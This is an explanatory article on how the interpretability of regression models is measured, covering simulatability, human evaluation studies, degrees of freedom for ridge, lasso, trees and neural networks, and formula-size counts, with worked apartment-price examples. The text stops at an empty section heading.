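# Measuring whether a regression model is interpretable: degrees of freedom, complexity, accuracy and human prediction studies

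## What it means for a regression model to be interpretable

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price or a blood pressure, from other facts about a case. People call the model interpretable when they can understand how it gets from the facts to the number. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that understanding. Most compute something from the model itself, such as how many terms it has. A smaller group shows people models and records what they can do with them.

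Take a small linear model for apartment prices, with invented numbers:

predicted price = $50,000 + $4,000 × floor area in square metres + $30,000 × number of bathrooms − $2,000 × minutes' walk to the station

Whether someone understands a regression model depends on the task used to test her. Suppose she reads a formula that predicts a price of $310,000 for a 60-square-metre apartment with one bathroom, five minutes from the station. She could show that she understands it by working out the prediction for an apartment she has not seen before, or by saying that a second bathroom adds $30,000 without doing the rest of the sum. She could also spot that the formula will be wrong for a studio with four bathrooms, because it adds $30,000 for each one however small the apartment is. She may well manage one of these tasks and fail at the others.

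She could do all of this and still know little about apartments. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) separates understanding a model from using the model to understand the world. The formula adds $30,000 to its predicted price for each bathroom, but an owner who builds another bathroom won't necessarily sell for $30,000 more.

### Regression terms and model types

The facts about each apartment are the model's features, and the price is the outcome. The multipliers are coefficients, and the $50,000 starting price for every apartment is the intercept. A fitting procedure is the rule that turns past sales into a formula, and the fitted model is the resulting formula. The distinction matters because some measures of complexity, including degrees of freedom, describe the procedure, while the reader sees only the fitted model.

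To find out how accurate a fitted model is, researchers try it on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in the fitting. Say three held-out apartments sold for $300,000, $350,000 and $400,000, and the model predicted $310,000, $340,000 and $420,000. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss, here about $14,000. It comes in the units of the outcome and has no upper limit. R² compares the model with the crude policy of predicting the average price every time:

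R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the true prices and their average)

For the three apartments, R² is 0.88. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than predicting the average price every time scores below zero. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, prefer R² because an error of $14,000 means little to someone who does not know how widely prices vary. On any one dataset, R² and the dollar error rank models in the same order.

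A handful of model types turn up again and again in work on interpretability.

Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the data used to fit the model. It generally gives every feature a nonzero coefficient, however little the feature helps, so a model with thirty features has a thirty-term formula.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. This shrinks the coefficients towards zero but rarely makes any of them exactly zero, so the reader usually has just as many to interpret.

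*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, which limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Some coefficients then become exactly zero and their features drop out of the formula, which Tibshirani says "hence gives interpretable models". This is a claim about readers, so experiments can test whether people are able to interpret the models.

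A regression tree sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions (is the floor area above 70 square metres? is there more than one bathroom?) and predicts the average outcome of the past cases with the same answers. The fitting procedure adds questions one at a time to reduce the error, then usually prunes the tree.

An additive model, also called a generalized additive model or GAM, keeps the sum but replaces each coefficient with a curve. For example, each extra square metre of floor area might add a lot to the prediction up to 80 square metres and very little after that. Explainable boosting machines, a recent type of additive model, build the curves by gradient boosting and can add terms for pairs of features.

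Symbolic regression searches for a short formula, made from operations such as addition, division and logarithms, that fits the data well. It does not fix the shape of the formula in advance.

People understand these models in different ways. Räz points out that anyone who learns how one more square metre changes a linear model's prediction for one apartment knows how it changes the prediction for all of them. With a tree, the reader cannot infer the model's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another, and has to start from the overall layout of the questions. An additive model is between the two, because the effect of a longer walk depends on how long the walk already is but not on the other features.

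Räz lists four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, larger size, more complicated curves for single features, and more or messier interactions between features. These do not form a single scale of difficulty. For example, a small tree can involve interactions among several features and still be easy to read, because each step is a yes-or-no question.

### Simulating the whole and understanding the parts

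Much of the later literature takes its terms from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. In practice, the person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The apartment formula is simulatable, but it would not be with 300 features, even though it would still be linear. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor trees are interpretable by nature, since a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

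Lipton admitted that "reasonable time" is vague, but added that human cognition is limited enough to keep the vagueness within several orders of magnitude. That range is narrow enough to rule out a network with millions of parameters, but it does not help in choosing between a formula with two features and one with eight, which is the sort of choice that studies of regression models deal with.

A decision tree with ten questions on every path contains 1,023 questions in all, but each prediction uses only ten of them. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

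Experimenters measure simulatability by how accurately a person can predict a model's output for a given input from what they are shown of the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) gives much the same definition and describes a recent move to replace the people with language models. This measure is looser than Lipton's definition because a good guess counts as much as a finished calculation. A person who has seen a model price twenty apartments may guess well without seeing any of its coefficients.

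Lipton calls a different property "decomposability", meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A price model with 300 plainly named features is decomposable because anyone can look up how much it adds for a balcony, even though 300 terms are too many to add up mentally. A model with only two features, "component 1" and "component 2", left over from earlier statistical processing, is easy to add up but isn't decomposable, because its features have no intuitive meaning.

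*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, instead treats every simulatable model as decomposable. This holds if simulating a model means reasoning about it, but the two-component model is a counterexample if doing the arithmetic counts as simulating it.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that tested simulatability and decomposability on mathematical formulas. For simulatability, respondents chose a formula's output from several options. For decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes within an interval. For the apartment model, a simulatability question would be what the model predicts for this apartment, and a decomposability question would be whether the prediction rises or falls as the walk goes from five minutes to fifteen.

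Readers can also take too much from a model's individual coefficients, because the meaning of each one depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Researchers often apply these labels to whole model types. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes linear and additive models mainly as decomposable, and trees and symbolic formulas as simulatable. That seems fair as a rough guide, but it can mislead in both directions for a particular fitted model. The apartment formula is linear, and anyone with a pencil can simulate it. A symbolic formula with a sine inside a logarithm may be short and still be too hard for most people to evaluate without a calculator.

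### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a model with real users doing the real task. For the price model, a researcher might have a bank's valuers work with and without seeing the formula, and count how many bad valuations they catch each way. This gives the most direct evidence but costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help with the same task.

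Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that they need no special training. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would change it. For example, they might say that the model's price for an apartment would fall from $310,000 to $300,000 if the walk were five minutes longer. Researchers can also show participants two explanations and ask which is better, though this tests whether an explanation looks good, not whether anyone can use it.

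Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces measurements on people with a proxy computed from the model. The number of non-zero coefficients is a common proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments on people have validated the type of model or the proxy, though they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. So using fewer features than another method shows that a method's models are more interpretable only if someone has shown that fewer features help. Even then, the count may not be comparable across types of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are stored example cases.

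Researchers rarely test explainable AI methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested human evaluation. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The search will have missed papers that describe their human studies in other words, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the figure would be only 7%. Of the 128 studies, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable.

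A paper can reasonably rely on someone else's experiment, so the 0.7% does not mean that all the other papers are unfounded. Still, 128 studies are not much evidence, and they cover every kind of AI system, not just regression.

### What designers change and what researchers observe

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that nobody can manipulate or measure interpretability directly. They treat it as a latent property, which researchers have to infer from factors a designer can change and outcomes a researcher can observe, much as psychologists infer anxiety from behaviour and questionnaires. The factors include the number of features, the complexity of the model, whether users see the coefficients, and the layout of the screen. The outcomes include how well people predict the model's output, how closely they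 follow its predictions, and whether they catch its mistakes.

The outcomes need separate measurements. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues score the first outcome with simulation error, the absolute difference between the model's output and the participant's guess of that output. Someone who guesses $280,000 when the model gives $310,000 has a simulation error of $30,000, regardless of the apartment's actual sale price. A factor can improve one outcome without changing another. In their apartment-price experiments, people who saw a two-feature formula predicted its output better but were no better at correcting its mistakes.

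On this view, a coefficient count is a factor and simulation error is an outcome, so anyone who reports the count as a measure of interpretability assumes that the two are linked. Räz's four sources of difficulty are also factors. They are plausible, but the argument for them is based on close examination of the models rather than observation of people using them.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and they locate it mainly in the model's form rather than in people's behaviour. They say Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever value its constant takes. That seems right for a physicist, but $4,000 per square metre is easier to work with than $3,987.42 for someone pricing apartments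 on paper, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues rounded their coefficients for readability. Under a definition based on form alone, the two pricing formulas would be equally interpretable, though a test on people could find a difference between them.

Proxies remain attractive because they take little effort to compute. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs, and no one could run a human study on that scale. They used structural proxies such as sparsity and tree size, and said they had not tried to quantify interpretability itself because it has no accepted metric. Counting the three coefficients in the apartment formula takes a second, but finding out whether people do better with three than with six, and at which task, requires testing people on both formulas.

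## Computing the degrees of freedom of a regression fit

Suppose an analyst fits a price formula to fifty apartment sales. If she corrects one recorded price by $1,000 and refits, the formula's prediction for that apartment will also move, perhaps by $50 or perhaps by $900. Degrees of freedom add up this sensitivity over all the cases, so they measure how closely a fitting procedure follows the outcomes in its data. Statisticians use them to judge how far to trust a model's error on the data used to fit it, and as a general measure of complexity. They equal the number of coefficients for ordinary least squares, but not for most other procedures.

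### Least squares and other linear fits

The simplest procedure predicts the average price for every apartment. With fifty sales, adding $1,000 to one price raises the average by $20, so each apartment's prediction has a sensitivity of 1/50 to its own price. The fifty sensitivities add up to 1, which matches the one number the procedure estimates, the average.

Ordinary least squares extends this to more coefficients. Write the fifty prices as a column y and the features as a table X, with one row per apartment and one column per coefficient, including a column of ones for the intercept. The predictions for the apartments in the data, called the fitted values and written ŷ, are then

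ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y. The i-th entry on its diagonal is the sensitivity of apartment i's fitted value to apartment i's price, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace, tr(H). The trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

tr(H) = tr(XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹) = p

where p is the number of coefficients. (This assumes that no column of X is a combination of the others.) The apartment formula with three features and an intercept therefore has four degrees of freedom. With fifty sales the average sensitivity is 4/50, or $80 for every $1,000, and apartments with unusual features have more than that.

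The trace gives the degrees of freedom of any linear smoother, a procedure whose fitted values are weighted sums of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the features. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, give the example of nearest-neighbour averaging, which has no coefficients. For 100 apartments, each prediction could be the average price of the five most similar apartments, including the apartment itself. Each price would then have a weight of 1/5 in its own fitted value, so the procedure would have 100/5 = 20 degrees of freedom.

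Smoothing splines, which are flexible curves with a penalty on bending, have fewer degrees of freedom than coefficients. A spline fitted to 100 distinct points has more than 100 coefficients. In Wang and colleagues' calculations with 100 cases, it had 7.33 degrees of freedom under a light penalty and 3.00 under a penalty 100 times heavier.

### Ridge regression and the lasso

Ridge regression is also a linear smoother. Its penalty λ changes the hat matrix to X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and the trace becomes

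df = Σ dⱼ² ÷ (dⱼ² + λ)

The dⱼ are the singular values of X. Each one measures how widely the cases spread along one of p perpendicular directions in the features. Ridge shrinks the fit heavily along directions where the cases barely differ and hardly at all where they differ a lot.

Take four coefficients, squared singular values of 100, 25, 4 and 1, and λ = 4:

100/104 + 25/29 + 4/8 + 1/5 ≈ 0.96 + 0.86 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 2.52

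The fit has about 2.52 degrees of freedom, and the formula still has four coefficients. With λ = 0 it would have 4 degrees of freedom, and with a very large λ it would have almost none. (Anyone comparing λ across papers should check the scaling. Some divide the sum of squared errors by the number of cases first, which makes the same λ a much stronger penalty.)

The lasso is not a linear smoother, because the features it keeps depend on the outcomes, but its degrees of freedom simply equal the expected number of nonzero coefficients. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proved that the number of nonzero coefficients in a single fit is an unbiased estimate, so an analyst whose fit has six nonzero coefficients can report six degrees of freedom and be right on average.

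This is surprising, because choosing features by looking at the outcomes should add degrees of freedom beyond one for each feature kept. Ryan Tibshirani's *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) explains why it doesn't for the lasso. The search makes the fit follow the outcomes more closely, but the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which makes the fit follow them less closely. In expectation, the two effects cancel exactly.

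The result assumes normally distributed noise and a penalty fixed in advance, so it does not apply when an analyst tries many penalties on the same data and keeps the best. It is also specific to the lasso. The number of nonzero coefficients is not an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom for the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties.

### The general definition and the gap in training error

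A definition that covers every procedure has to allow for the outcomes changing the form of the fit, as they do when a tree picks its questions. Imagine that the same fifty apartments could sell again and again, each time at a true expected price μᵢ plus fresh random noise with variance σ². The analyst reruns her whole procedure on each set of prices. Then

df = Σ cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) ÷ σ²

The covariance is large when an apartment's fitted value tends to be high in the reruns where its sale price is high. For a linear smoother, ŷᵢ is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and only the term containing yᵢ is correlated with yᵢ. The covariance is therefore σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of the hat matrix, so the definition again gives the trace of that matrix.

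The reason for choosing this quantity is its link to optimism, which is the amount by which error on the training data understates error on new outcomes. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2017), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give the proof, which goes back to Bradley Efron in 1986. Let yᵢ* be a new sale price for apartment i, with the same expected price and independent noise. The fitted value has nothing to do with the new noise, so the expected squared miss is

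E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

The old noise did influence the fitted value, which adds a term:

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2 cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Subtract the second line from the first and add up over the cases:

expected error on new outcomes − expected training error = 2 Σ cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = 2σ² × df

where both errors are sums of squares. So each degree of freedom makes the training error look better than it should by 2σ². Criteria for choosing models, such as Mallows's Cp and AIC, add a penalty based on degrees of freedom to correct for this.

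For the apartments, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $20,000 and the four-coefficient formula has the right form. The root-mean-square error is then about $19,200 on the fifty training prices and $20,800 on new prices for the same apartments. If the analyst adds sixteen useless features, for twenty coefficients in total, the error falls to about $15,500 on the training prices and rises to about $23,700 on the new ones.

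### Estimating degrees of freedom by perturbing the outcomes

Nobody can resell the same fifty apartments a thousand times. In a simulation, where the researcher knows the true expected values, she can draw new outcomes and compute the covariances directly, as Wang and colleagues do. With one real dataset she needs another way. Ye proposed one in 1998 under the name of generalized degrees of freedom, and Elder (2003), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, sets it out as a recipe:

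1. Draw a small random number for each case from a normal distribution and add it to that case's outcome.
2. Rerun the whole fitting procedure on the altered outcomes, including any feature selection, pruning or tuning, and record the new fitted values.
3. Repeat with fresh noise. Elder used 50 rounds.
4. For each case, fit a straight line to its recorded fitted values against the noise added to its own outcome. The slope estimates that case's sensitivity.
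5. Add up the slopes.

Suppose that in three rounds one apartment's price changes by −$6,000, +$2,000 and +$9,000, and its fitted value changes by about −$1,200, +$400 and +$1,800. The line through these points has a slope of about 0.2. Real results scatter around the line because the noise added to the other apartments' prices also changes this fitted value, so the method needs many rounds. One could instead compute one total per round and average the totals. Elder judged the line-fitting version more robust, and Hauenstein, Dormann and Wood (2016), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom*, found that averaging the totals converged poorly.

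The researcher has to choose how much noise to add. Elder's rule of thumb is half the standard deviation of the noise already in the data. If the added noise is too weak ever to change which feature a procedure selects, the slopes reflect only the refitting of the coefficients and miss the effect of the selection. Very large noise hides the pattern in the data, so the researcher is effectively measuring the procedure on a different dataset.

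Between those extremes, the size of the noise often matters little. Hauenstein and colleagues tried noise of an eighth, a quarter and a half of the standard deviation in their simulated data. Their estimates changed little with the noise level unless they perturbed many cases at once. For boosted trees, however, the estimates fell slightly as the noise grew. For neural networks and random forests, which give different fits each time even on identical data, stronger noise made the estimates less variable.

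The bigger drawback is the amount of computation. Hauenstein and colleagues perturbed 50 of 250 simulated cases at a time and needed about 25,000 fits before the estimate settled. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a tenth of the data to measure prediction error, settled after about 1,000 fits. The difference in computing time is negligible for a least squares fit that takes a millisecond but large for a model that takes an hour to fit.

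The researchers' estimates were sensible where they could check them. A linear model with 15 coefficients came out at 15.1. A neural network came out at 58.7 and boosted trees at 38.5, but there was no known answer to compare these with. A random forest, which averages hundreds of trees, came out at −0.04. Predicting the overall average for every case has one degree of freedom, so this estimate makes the forest simpler than a constant prediction and is no use as a measure of its complexity. Two of the researchers independently rewrote the code to rule out a mistake. The team attributed the result to the forest's own randomness, which they thought was larger than the effect of the added noise.

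### Neural networks

The number of weights in a neural network is a poor guide to its flexibility, so networks are a natural use for the perturbation method. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, applied it to small networks with one hidden layer, which have (p + 2)H + 1 weights for p inputs and H hidden units. Because the outcomes were yes or no, the researchers could not add a little noise to them. Instead, they flipped a few outcomes at a time, refitting the network each time, until they had flipped every outcome once. They repeated this cycle 100 times.

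One set of simulations used 200 cases whose outcomes were unrelated to the inputs, so anything the network fitted was noise. The weight decay in the table is a ridge-style penalty on the weights.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Weights | Degrees of freedom, weight decay 0.01 | Degrees of freedom, weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes/no | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 yes/no | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
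| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

Two yes-or-no inputs have only four possible combinations, so the network can produce at most four different predictions, however many weights it has. This probably explains why the estimate stays just under four. With eight continuous inputs, the degrees of freedom exceed the number of weights, so the weight count can be either too high or too low as an estimate of the degrees of freedom.

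Zhou and Landsittel compared this with an estimate based on cross-validation, which came to about 404 for the largest network, twice the number of cases. They concluded that the perturbation estimate was more stable. Hauenstein and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about yes-or-no outcomes. They found that the perturbation estimate could change by a factor of two for networks and additive models depending on how many outcomes they flipped together, and they recommended cross-validation. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of flips, since Zhou and Landsittel never flipped more than 10% of the outcomes at once, while Hauenstein and colleagues flipped a much larger share. For numeric outcomes, the subject here, both groups start from a method that works reasonably well on linear models.

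### The cost of searching for features

The perturbation method reruns the whole procedure because searching through candidate features makes a fit follow the data more closely, even when the final formula is short. Elder gives the example of a 2001 data-mining contest where the winning entry used only three variables, but contestants had 140,000 to choose from and 2,000 cases. With that many candidates, some will match the outcomes well by luck.

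Best subset selection tries every combination of features and fits the winning combination by ordinary least squares. Tibshirani simulated 20 cases with 10 candidate features, drew the outcomes 100 times, and ran both best subset selection and the lasso on each draw. When best subset selection kept slightly fewer than three features on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom, because the search adds degrees of freedom and the method does no shrinking to offset them. The lasso's degrees of freedom matched the number of features it kept, as the theory predicts.

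Tibshirani calls the excess of the degrees of freedom over the number of selected features the search degrees of freedom. He derived a formula for it when the features are uncorrelated. In one of his examples, there are 100 features, the outcomes are pure noise, and the penalty keeps every feature whose estimated coefficient is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. The procedure keeps about 32 features, and the search adds nearly 50 degrees of freedom. The search adds none if the penalty is so low that every feature stays in, or so high that none does, because then there is no choice to make.

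Many analysts let the lasso pick the features and then refit the chosen ones by least squares to undo the shrinkage. But the shrinkage was offsetting the degrees of freedom added by searching for features, and refitting removes that offset. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) found that the refitted version generally has more degrees of freedom than nonzero coefficients. It still has fewer degrees of freedom than best subset selection or forward stepwise selection, which adds one feature at a time. The refitted formula has the same terms as the original lasso formula and differs only in the values of the coefficients.

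Regression trees search even harder, because each split involves choosing both a feature and a cut-off. If someone fixed the questions in advance, a tree would have one degree of freedom for each leaf, since it predicts one average per leaf. Wang and colleagues grew unpruned trees on 100 simulated cases and estimated what they actually used:

| Leaves | 1 candidate feature | 5 candidate features | 10 candidate features |
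|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 48.5 |

A tree with two leaves has only one split, and a reader can understand it quickly. But it uses between 5.7 and 9.9 degrees of freedom, depending on how many features the fitting procedure searched to choose the split.

Elder found a similar result with the perturbation method. On 100 points with two features, each additional split added about 3.67 degrees of freedom to a tree. When he included eight random features unrelated to the outcome, this rose to 4.96. Small trees often didn't use the random features, so the increase would not be visible in the finished tree.

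He also tried bagging, which fits several trees to random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. Using five trees reduced the degrees of freedom per split from 3.67 to 3.05, counting one split allowed in each of the five trees as a single split. Averaging smooths out the jumps that make a single tree responsive to individual outcomes. By this measure, five trees together are simpler than one, though a person would have to read all five and average their predictions.

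Some software makes a rough allowance for searching. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, build a formula from straight lines that bend at chosen points, and the software adds a fixed penalty for each bend when it decides how many to keep. Wang and colleagues found that the software's degrees of freedom differed from the actual ones in every setting they tried. Correcting the penalty made the predictions more accurate, especially with many features, though choosing the penalty by cross-validation did slightly better still. The degrees of freedom that such a program reports may therefore rest on an assumption and differ from the actual number.

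### When degrees of freedom stop working as a parameter count

Janson and colleagues showed that a procedure that keeps the best 5 of 15 features can have degrees of freedom outside the range of 5 to 15, and that allowing it more features can lower the number. Both results conflict with the common reading of nine degrees of freedom as "as complex as a regression with nine coefficients".

The researchers simulated 50 cases with 15 features and ran best subset selection at every model size. At several sizes, the procedure had more than 15 degrees of freedom. With all 15 features, best subset selection becomes ordinary least squares, which has exactly 15, so the degrees of freedom must fall somewhere as the model grows. Forward stepwise selection behaved the same way. They report generating a few datasets before finding one with a substantial drop, so the example shows that this can happen in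 an ordinary-looking problem but is little evidence of how often it does.

A more extreme example has only two cases. Both have a true expected outcome of 10,000, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The model has one coefficient per case but may keep only one of them. It predicts the larger outcome exactly and predicts zero for the other, so a tiny difference in the noise decides which case gets a fitted value of about 10,000. That case always has the larger noise value, so the covariances between the outcomes and fitted values add up to about 10,000 times the expected larger of two standard normal numbers, which is 0.564. This predicts roughly 5,640 degrees of freedom. The simulation gave about 5,630, even though the procedure estimates only one number from two data points.

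The optimism identity still holds here, so the training error understates the error on new outcomes by twice that amount, but 5,630 is not a number of parameters. Janson and colleagues prove that the degrees of freedom can be inflated in the same way for any procedure that minimizes squared error over a non-convex set of allowed fits, meaning a set where the point midway between two allowed fits may not be allowed. Choosing a subset of features is one such procedure. The degrees of freedom of a convex procedure cannot exceed the dimension of its set of allowed fits, but they can still fall as the set grows.

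### New inputs and overparameterized models

The classical definition compares old and new outcomes for the same apartments, but a buyer usually wants a price for an apartment that was not in the data. This difference becomes serious for models with more coefficients than cases, because they can interpolate, or reproduce every training outcome exactly. If ŷᵢ = yᵢ for every case, each covariance is σ² and the degrees of freedom equal the number of cases, n, whether the fitted curve is smooth or wildly jagged.

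Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, extend the definition to new inputs. They start from the fact that an ordinary least squares fit with d features has classical optimism proportional to d, so one can define the degrees of freedom of any model as the size of the least squares fit with the same optimism. They then replace the classical optimism with the gap between mean squared error on entirely new cases and mean squared training error. For least squares on normally distributed features, with a correct linear form, that gap is

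σ² × (d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

To find a model's degrees of freedom, d, the analyst estimates its error on new cases by cross-validation, subtracts the training error, and solves for d. This also requires an estimate of σ², for which Patil and colleagues suggest the prediction error of the best model available. The resulting d always lies between 0 and n − 1.

Two models that reproduce 100 training prices exactly each have 100 degrees of freedom under the classical definition. Under the new definition, a model with a mean squared error of 1.5σ² on new apartments has about 50, and one with an error of 3σ² has about 69.

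Under this version, which Patil and colleagues call emergent, a model with the wrong shape has more degrees of freedom because it makes larger errors on new cases. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model with four coefficients to 100 cases, and the curvature it misses has as much variance as the noise. By Patil and colleagues' large-sample formula, the model has nearly 8 degrees of freedom. They also define an intrinsic version, in which the analyst trains and tests the procedure on pure noise, so there is no shape to get wrong. The four-coefficient model then has about 4. The intrinsic version is less misleading for comparison with what a reader has to work through, because the model has the same number of terms either way.

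In their illustration, Patil and colleagues fit a linear model to 100 cases with up to 300 features. When there are more features than cases, they choose the smallest coefficients that reproduce the data. Beyond 100 features, the intrinsic degrees of freedom fall as the number of features grows. The most accurate model has more features than cases and relatively few degrees of freedom.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, use an adjusted parameter count to explain double descent. As researchers add parameters to some models, error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again once the parameters outnumber the cases. The second fall seems to contradict the usual view that too much complexity hurts. Curth and colleagues reran earlier experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression, using images of handwritten digits. They noticed that the earlier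 researchers had changed what they were adding partway through. With trees, for example, those researchers first added leaves to one tree, then averaged more and more trees once it could grow no further.

Curth and colleagues write each prediction as a weighted sum of the training outcomes. To get their count, they square the weights for each new input and add them up, average these sums over the new inputs, and multiply by n, the number of training cases. If each prediction averages the outcomes of the five nearest of 100 training cases, the squared weights add up to 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5, and the count is 100 × 1/5 = 20, the same as the trace. A model that spreads its weight over more training cases has a lower count. In all three experiments, the count stopped rising when they switched to the other way of adding parameters. When they plotted error against this count, the curves returned to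 the familiar U shape. They did not test deep neural networks.

The adjusted count takes the weights as given, even though the outcomes helped to choose them. This matters for trees because the count describes how much the finished model averages but omits the degrees of freedom added by the search for splits. Applied to the training data, it gives a two-leaf tree exactly 2 parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues' simulations found between 5.7 and 9.9 degrees of freedom.

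### Twenty coefficients or one

Two small examples show the mismatch that matters most to someone who has to read the formula. Both use 20 orthonormal predictors, so the columns of X are perpendicular and every singular value is 1, and neither includes an intercept.

In one example, an analyst runs ridge regression with λ = 9. Each of the 20 directions contributes 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the fit has 2 degrees of freedom. Her formula still has 20 coefficients, so working out a prediction by hand takes 20 multiplications.

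In the other, the outcomes are pure noise, and the analyst keeps only the predictor that fits them best. With orthonormal predictors, the 20 candidate coefficients are independent normal numbers with variance σ², and the best predictor is the one with the largest squared coefficient. The true expected outcomes are all zero, so the sum of the covariances is the expected value of Σ ŷᵢyᵢ, which equals the expected largest squared coefficient. Dividing by σ² gives the expected maximum of 20 squared standard normals, or about 4.9 degrees of freedom. Tibshirani describes a more general result by Ye, in which keeping the best k predictors gives degrees of freedom equal to the expected sum of the k largest squares. Keeping all 20 predictors therefore gives 20 degrees of freedom, the same as ordinary least squares.

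The one-term formula has more than twice the degrees of freedom of the 20-term formula. This helps the analyst judge how much the training error understates her model's error on new data, but a reader who wants to predict the output would still much prefer the one-term formula.

The reader could not recover the 4.9 degrees of freedom from the formula. Another analyst who picked the same predictor before looking at any outcomes would have gotten the same formula from least squares, but her fit would have had one degree of freedom.

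## Counting what a reader has to work through

A ridge formula with 20 printed coefficients can have two degrees of freedom, so anyone choosing a model for people to use needs a number that describes the finished model. Some researchers count the parts of the written model. Others vary the inputs, record the outputs, and measure how complicated the resulting function is. The formula below is simple enough to try both on:

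y = 2 + 3x₁ − x₂ + max(0, x₃ − 1)

The last term is zero until x₃ reaches 1, then increases by 1 for each unit increase in x₃. With x₁ = 4, x₂ = 5 and x₃ = 3, the prediction is 2 + 12 − 5 + 2 = 11.

### Counts taken from the written model

The formula has three features and four coefficients: the intercept 2, the multipliers 3 and −1, and an unwritten 1 in front of the last term. The point where the bend starts is a fifth number, which a coefficient count leaves out. Working out a prediction takes six operations: one multiplication, two additions, two subtractions and one choice of the larger number. If x₃ is below 1, the reader can drop the last term after one comparison, which reduces the total to four operations, including the comparison.

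For trees, researchers usually report the depth, the number of nodes or the number of leaves, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. A node is either a question or a leaf. For linear models, they count the nonzero coefficients.

The runtime operation count applies to both regression formulas and trees. It is the number of operations a person has to do mentally, which are arithmetic for a formula and yes-or-no comparisons for a tree. Friedler and colleagues introduced this count and tested it on people, as Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019) describe in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*.

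Symbolic regression programs usually measure the size of a formula by adding up its tokens, which are its operations, features and constants. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst, 2025) gives addition, subtraction, multiplication, features and constants a weight of 1. Division and squaring have a weight of 2, sines and cosines 3, and exponentials, logarithms and square roots 4. The example formula has 13 tokens. The paper's list has no weight for "max", so the formula's size is 13 if "max" has the same weight as addition and 16 if it has the same weight as a logarithm. These weights are conventions, and a different set could change which of two formulas counts as simpler.

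### Comparing different families of models

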